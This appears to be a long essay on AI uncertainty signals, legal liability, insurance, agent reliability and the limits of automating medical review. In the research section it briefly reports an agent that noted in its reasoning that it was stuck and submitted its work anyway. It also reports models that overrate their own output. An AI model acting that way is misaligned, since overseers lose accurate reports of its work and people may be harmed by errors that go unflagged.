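Patients whose cases no doctor saw depend most on the log, because they have no doctor to question. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Under the product liability directive, a patient has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The final deadline is generally ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. A missed breast cancer may come to light two or three years after the mammogram. By then, a hospital that kept its logs for only the minimum period would no longer have the score.

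English courts can hold missing records against the party that should have kept them. Berz cites a case in which an employer had failed to carry out required noise tests, so the court judged the employee's evidence about the noise more favourably. In another case, the court refused to draw a conclusion from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. The EU directive has a similar weakness, since defendants must disclose only the evidence they have. A maker that never recorded its confidence scores would have none to hand over. Uncertainty signals will help injured patients much more if regulators require hospitals and makers to store them for as long as patients can sue.

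### The handover in a self-driving car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has an unusually clear rule on when responsibility passes from a machine to a person. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to step in. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, known as the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. Instead, a company authorised by the government, typically the car's maker or software developer, answers to the regulator.

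If the car approaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a transition demand, a request for the user to take over within a set period. The user's immunity lasts until they take control or the period ends. After that, they have a driver's ordinary responsibilities, even if they haven't taken control.

Under the Act, the user must be able to notice the demand and have enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a user who does nothing. International rules for one type of lane-keeping system require the car to wait at least ten seconds after the demand, except in emergencies, before it begins to stop itself.

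Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer must compensate them without requiring them to prove fault or establish who was in control. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. The courts have not yet tested this arrangement, because the government plans to bring the main self-driving scheme into effect only in the second half of 2027.

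A low-confidence flag on a scan is a kind of transition demand, but the law attaches no such conditions to it. Nobody checks that a radiologist is free to respond, and the flag may sit in a queue all night. A regulator could write similar conditions for hospitals. For example, it could require the software to hide its provisional "no bleed" until someone had read the scan, and to call the on-duty doctor if nobody opened the scan within an hour. Under a rule like the one for cars, reviewers would not be to blame for errors that the software never flagged.

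### Does liability follow control, or do warnings shift it?

Many people would consider it fair for whoever controls a decision to be liable for it. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* reports that Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has argued that developers should be liable for errors when a clinician used their software properly, but that the clinician should be liable if the software only assisted. A reliability signal would show which case applied, because the log would record which outputs the software marked as reliable and which it passed to the clinician.

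If the maker sets the threshold for warnings, it could shift liability to doctors by flagging more cases. In the first section's example, the signal released 6,000 of 7,500 cases with 60 errors and flagged the other 1,500, which contained 240. Suppose the maker raised the threshold so that only 1,000 cases were released, and that the errors were spread evenly over the original 6,000. The maker would then be liable for about 10 errors instead of 60. Doctors would get 6,500 flags instead of 1,500, and only 4.5% of the flags would mark a real error, down from 16%. The software would be no safer, but doctors would be more likely to ignore a warning and be blamed for the error.

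Several rules limit this tactic. The EU directive bars makers from contracting out of liability to injured people, and its preamble adds that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the leading American summary of product law, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out must do so instead of warning about it. In Britain, businesses can't use contract terms or notices to exclude liability for death or injury that their negligence causes. Hospitals also have little reason to buy software that hands back 87% of its cases.

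These rules mostly protect the patient, though, not the hospital or the doctor. The directive does not stop a maker from requiring a hospital to reimburse it for every claim arising from a flagged case. American makers of medical products can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, which makes a flag more valuable to them. In Britain, where software may fall outside the 1987 Act, the patient may have only a negligence claim, and a clear warning is good evidence that the maker took care.

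Further up the supply chain, the company that controls the signal may also not be the one that is liable. The maker of a general-purpose model may produce the signal and can change it by updating the model. But developers of narrow applications are more likely than developers of the underlying models to owe a duty of care to the people affected, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes application developers as squeezed between their customers and the model makers.

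Uncertainty warnings allow liability to be placed on whoever had control only if the person who receives a warning has the time and means to act on it. The best evidence of this is the number of flags per reviewer and the share that turn out to matter. Hospitals should record both and refuse contracts that make them liable for every flagged case, whether or not the reviewer could have acted on the warning.

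### What insurers will cover

Much of the compensation will come from insurers, but many policies don't mention AI, which leaves it unclear whether they cover a loss from an AI-assisted decision. Clyde & Co call this "silent AI". Other insurers have begun to exclude such losses explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Medical malpractice policies are separate, so these exclusions don't directly affect a doctor's own cover.

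Some insurers sell cover for AI that underperforms. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI makers against failing to deliver the performance they promised. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in initial tests. Both products depend on measured performance, so uncertainty estimates with a good record should make them cheaper.

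Much of the insurance premium could depend on the evidence about the error rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose software clears 20,000 scans a year without human review and is wrong on one in 1,000. One error in 20 leads to a payment, and the average payment is 200,000. The insurer can expect 20 errors and one payment a year, or 10 per scan, as much as human review would have cost. If the tests can't rule out an error rate of four in 1,000, a cautious insurer might charge 40 per scan. Better evidence could then cut the premium by three quarters without any change to the software.

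Such evidence doesn't remove insurers' fear of many claims at once. A careless radiologist harms patients at one hospital, while a faulty update could cause the same confident error at hundreds of hospitals in the same week. Insurers may respond by capping total payments for each software version.

Insurers could also use the signal to limit their cover, for example by refusing to pay when a doctor acted on an output with confidence below 98.5%. That would give doctors a strong reason to heed warnings. But a patient harmed by an ignored warning could then win in court against a doctor who had no cover for the claim. Patients of England's public hospitals wouldn't face that problem, because a state scheme pays their claims. For private clinics, regulators could require insurers to pay the patient even when such an exclusion applies and then recover the money from the clinic, as insurers do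 for self-driving cars.

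## What would still limit automation if the signals were reliable?

Suppose the evidence that insurers and regulators want already exists, so an output labelled 99% is right 99% of the time at every hospital and for every patient group that anyone has checked. Machines could then take over some work that people now review. Automation would still be limited because many jobs consist of long chains of actions, and some have no agreed right answer. Automating the easy cases also changes the work and pay of whoever handles the rest.

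### Small errors over many steps

An AI agent carries out a task in a series of steps, such as searching records, running code and sending messages. If a task has 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.99^20, or about 82%. For the whole task to succeed 98.5% of the time, the threshold in the first section's example, each step has to succeed about 99.92% of the time, which allows roughly one error in 1,300 steps.

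Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how long a task can be. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing without an error falls to s after

H = ln(s) / ln(p) steps.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps.

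Real errors are not independent, so the reliability of each step doesn't by itself determine the reliability of the task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and perfectly calibrated signals give each step a 99% chance of being correct. If no run ever contained more than one error, 20% of runs would contain one and the success rate would be 80%. If all the errors fell in the same runs, perhaps because one patient in 100 has a corrupted record, the success rate would be 99%. An organisation that wants to automate a whole task therefore needs a signal for the whole task, tested on whole tasks.

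Such a signal could be very valuable, because failures cluster in particular tasks. The research organisation METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which they succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest. With a signal that identified the first group, the agent could do those tasks alone, even though its average success rate at that length is only about 50%.

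Without an uncertainty signal, the only way to make a model more reliable is to assign it shorter tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes a May 2026 METR report that put the time horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

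Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total, so each step was a lookup and an addition. When they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes in later steps. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it, and GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps.

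Voting can push the error rate per step down much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves, without one mistake. Their system asks for each move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single response is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the winning answer is right with probability

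1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 99% and k at 4, the error rate is about one in 100 million, low enough to finish the puzzle about 99% of the time. The formula assumes that the responses are independent and that the right move is the most likely one. Someone also has to divide the task into tiny steps beforehand, which is easy for a puzzle but hard for most professional work.

### Agents that estimate their own success

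Agents are a long way from producing the reliable uncertainty estimates for whole tasks that this section assumes. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then had the same models estimate how likely the finished work was to be correct. The last column gives the chance that a random success received a higher estimate than a random failure. Guessing would give 50%.

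| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by nearly the same amount on good and bad work, so they became better calibrated but no better at distinguishing good work from bad.

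Newer models still overrate or underrate their own work. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave scores in the mid-90s to several of its programs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually rated its programs more than 10 points too low. For example, it gave 86% to two programs that earned 99.5% and 96.7%.

Training can improve an agent's uncertainty estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for predicting at each step whether it would eventually succeed, and its average calibration error in a simulated environment fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is what a supervisor needs to stop a run that is going wrong.

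Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but they did badly because those estimates were too high. This suggests that accurate estimates would correct much of agents' poor decision-making.

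Asking for help seems to be a separate skill from recognising uncertainty, however. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed or muddled, and gave them a tool for questioning a simulated colleague. With all the facts, four leading models solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. Some never noticed the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed them but didn't ask. In 45% of one category of failures on the database tasks, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Separate software could halt an agent whose confidence is low, but the agent would still have to know what to ask. Training did improve this skill in a smaller model, and gains on either type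 of task carried over to the other.

Interrupting a person also becomes harder to justify when several agents share that person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this situation, in which the right time for one agent to interrupt depends on how busy the person is and what the other agents need. In the threshold rule, the cost of a review, c, then rises as the queue grows, so the threshold falls. The paper mentions the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, where managers can adjust the escalation thresholds of customer-service agents when staff are short. A hospital that lowered its threshold when staff were short would send home riskier patients on its busiest nights.

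### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent needs much more confidence to send a letter than to draft one. As in the first section, assume a review costs 10 and the reviewer's error rate is 1%. If someone will read the draft anyway and a mistake costs 50 to fix, the agent may draft the letter alone at any confidence above 79%. If the agent sends the letter and a mistake discloses one patient's diagnosis to another, the cost might be 20,000, which raises the threshold to 98.95%. An agent that is 95% confident should therefore draft the letter but not send it.

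A check just before the irreversible step can also catch errors from all the earlier steps. In the 20-step task, an 18% chance of failure and a cost of 20,000 per failure give an expected loss of about 3,600. Retracing the whole task might take a reviewer an hour and cost 500, but the check is still easily worth it if the reviewer misses only 1% of failures or wrongly passes 1% of tasks.

Such checks would be rare in current use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions that customers' agents took through its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore the previous version. Claude also classified the actions without seeing what happened afterwards in the customers' systems. Agents that pay benefits or discharge patients would reach irreversible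 steps far more often.

### Judgements with no agreed answer

The letter example depends on how bad each error would be, which confidence scores don't measure. An agent may be equally sure of a letter's spelling and its address, but only a person or institution can decide how much worse a wrong address is than a misspelling.

In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) make the more basic objection that a percentage would misdescribe some uncertainty. They distinguish uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, which more data can reduce, from uncertainty about interpretation, where several readings of the same situation are legitimate. Their objection applies to the second kind, which partly reflects values that a profession is still working out.

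Delacroix and colleagues' main example is a patient who keeps coming back with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse. Software may give a probability for each possible illness, but the doctor also has to decide whether to ask about abuse directly and what to write in the record, when disclosure could endanger the patient. They fear that a display of probabilities would draw doctors' attention to what it measures, and that doctors would gradually lose the habit of noticing anything else. They would prefer software that prompts the doctor to give the patient more time to talk. They want professions, not developers, to decide together how software expresses uncertainty.

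But most of these decisions contain parts that someone can check. Delacroix and colleagues accept this, and give a 70% likelihood of bacterial infection as an example of a reasonable use of a number. In the abuse case, software could reliably report that the patient has made nine visits in six months, or estimate the chance that an old fracture came from a fall. Calibrated estimates of those facts would help the doctor, who would still have to decide what to do.

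Software could also forecast experts' judgments, for example that 80% of senior colleagues would ask the patient directly. Researchers could test such forecasts, but they measure agreement rather than correctness, and relying on them would tend to preserve the profession's current beliefs. Current models may not be good at making these forecasts either. When METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

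The objection is convincing for decisions like the one about the patient's record, but much weaker for a head scan, because the patient either has a bleed or doesn't. The worry about attention applies to both, but it is a prediction about how doctors will behave. Delacroix and colleagues offer no experiment to support it or to show that their alternative works better.

### Fewer cases, but harder ones

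Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays a day, 75 easy ones at a minute each and 25 difficult ones at five minutes each. Software that cleared every easy X-ray would remove 75% of the X-rays but only 75 of the 200 minutes of reading. The remaining X-rays would take five minutes each, up from an average of two. A manager who still expected 100 X-rays a day would be asking for more than eight hours of continuous difficult reading.

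Measured time savings are smaller than one would expect from the number of acceptable outputs. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI and Chest X-Rays* describes a trial in which an AI assistant cut the average reading time for nearly 12,000 chest X-rays from 189 seconds to 160, or 15%. In another study, chest radiologists accepted 64% of AI-written reports without changes. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford, says revising a draft can be as burdensome as writing a report from scratch. A signal that marked the acceptable drafts would save much more time, but only if radiologists could sign them without reading the X-rays.

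The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, described how automation erodes people's skills. Designers automate the routine work and leave people the situations the machine can't handle, while removing the practice that prepared them for those situations.

Evidence from medicine is recent and limited. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. These doctors still did every examination themselves, with the AI only assisting, so radiologists who stopped seeing routine films would lose more practice than they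 did.

Research on airline pilots hints at which skills fade first when people rely on automation. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of its position and recognising instrument failures. The cases that AI leaves to people are likely to demand the same kind of thinking.

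Loss of skill would also lower the threshold. If the reviewers' error rate rises from 1% to 2%, the threshold in the first section's example falls from 98.5% to 97.5%. The machine then takes over more cases, people practise less, and their error rate may rise again. Even if the hospital applies the rule correctly at every step, it ends up with worse reviewers for the cases that most need them.

Random audits would still give radiologists a little practice. If a hospital with ten radiologists audits 1,000 automated films a year, each would read about two a week, which is probably too few to maintain their skills. Airlines regularly check pilots in simulators, and hospitals could check radiologists using stored scans with known answers. They would have to pay for this out of the savings from automation.

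### Acceptance and payment

Patients and clinicians may refuse unreviewed decisions even when the software is accurate. Walton and colleagues assessed DERM, the skin-cancer software, and found that both groups generally favoured using it somewhere in the process. But there was very substantial resistance to leaving out the dermatologist, particularly among clinicians. Walton and colleagues conclude that autonomous discharge needs more evidence of a clear benefit to patients with no loss of accuracy. Better reliability estimates could supply some of that evidence, but they would not meet a worried patient's need to talk to someone.

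Radiologists are divided too. At RSNA's 2025 meeting, Warren Gefter argued that AI is not yet accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to read chest X-rays alone, and Saurabh Jha argued that it is. In an informal poll, 68.4% sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. Respondents chose to take part and had a stake in the answer, so the poll is weak evidence about the profession. Gefter's objections are largely about reliability, and a trustworthy signal would address at least some of them.

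Other conditions for automation could not be met even with reliable signals. Hong estimates that 15% to 20% of AI-written reports contain unsupported statements, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that never took place. She expects this to improve soon, but says that autonomy requires clear rules on responsibility and no unsupported statements at all. A reliable signal could be used to hold back doubtful reports, but neither it nor a radiologist could guarantee zero errors.

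Payment rules can block automation even when everyone accepts it. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, splits the fee for an X-ray into a technical part for taking the image and a professional part for a physician's interpretation and written report. If software clears an X-ray without a physician, nobody earns the professional part, so a practice that depends on those fees would lose income by automating. Autonomous eye screening needed its own billing code and did not get one until 2021, three years after the FDA authorised the screening system IDx-DR.

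Insurers also set fees per film for a mixture of easy and difficult work. If each of the 100 films above earns 8, the radiologist makes 800 in 200 minutes, or 4 a minute. If AI reads the easy films, the remaining 25 earn the radiologist 200 in 125 minutes, or 1.6 a minute. The radiologist's hourly income therefore falls by 60% unless the insurer raises the fee for difficult films. This obstacle is much smaller where hospitals pay salaries, as the NHS does, because the hospital benefits from the time saved.

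### High-stakes use without any signal

Professionals have adopted general-purpose AI without waiting for reliability estimates. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 British family doctors by Charlotte Blease and colleagues, 20% said they used generative AI in their clinical work, and 28% of those used it to suggest diagnoses. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Neither the doctors nor the lawyers had a calibrated score for each answer, so the lack of one did not stop them from using these tools.

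These users still formally made the decisions, though, with doctors making the diagnosis and lawyers signing the brief. Missing estimates could have little effect on whether people adopt AI but a large effect on whether they remove the human reviewer. Anthropic's data give some indication of how people make the decision about review now. About 73% of agents' actions appeared to involve a person in some way, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where errors are usually harder to spot. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. People are apparently cutting back on review where it is most tedious, which is not necessarily where the agent is most reliable.

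Experience changes how people supervise as well. New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have learned to sense when it goes wrong. That may be good enough for code, which a programmer can watch, test and restore, but a hospital can't learn the same way from missed cancers that come to light two years later.

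In medicine, laboratories and eye clinics dropped human review without calibrated estimates, but English hospitals would still need a person to review every X-ray even if the estimates were perfect. A lack of reliable estimates is most likely to be what limits automation where the law already allows it, outcomes can eventually show who was right, and review is expensive. DERM's discharges meet all three conditions. An NHS trust could test whether missing estimates are the constraint there by showing a validated score to a random half of its reviewers and comparing how many discharges each half overturned and how many cancers each half found.
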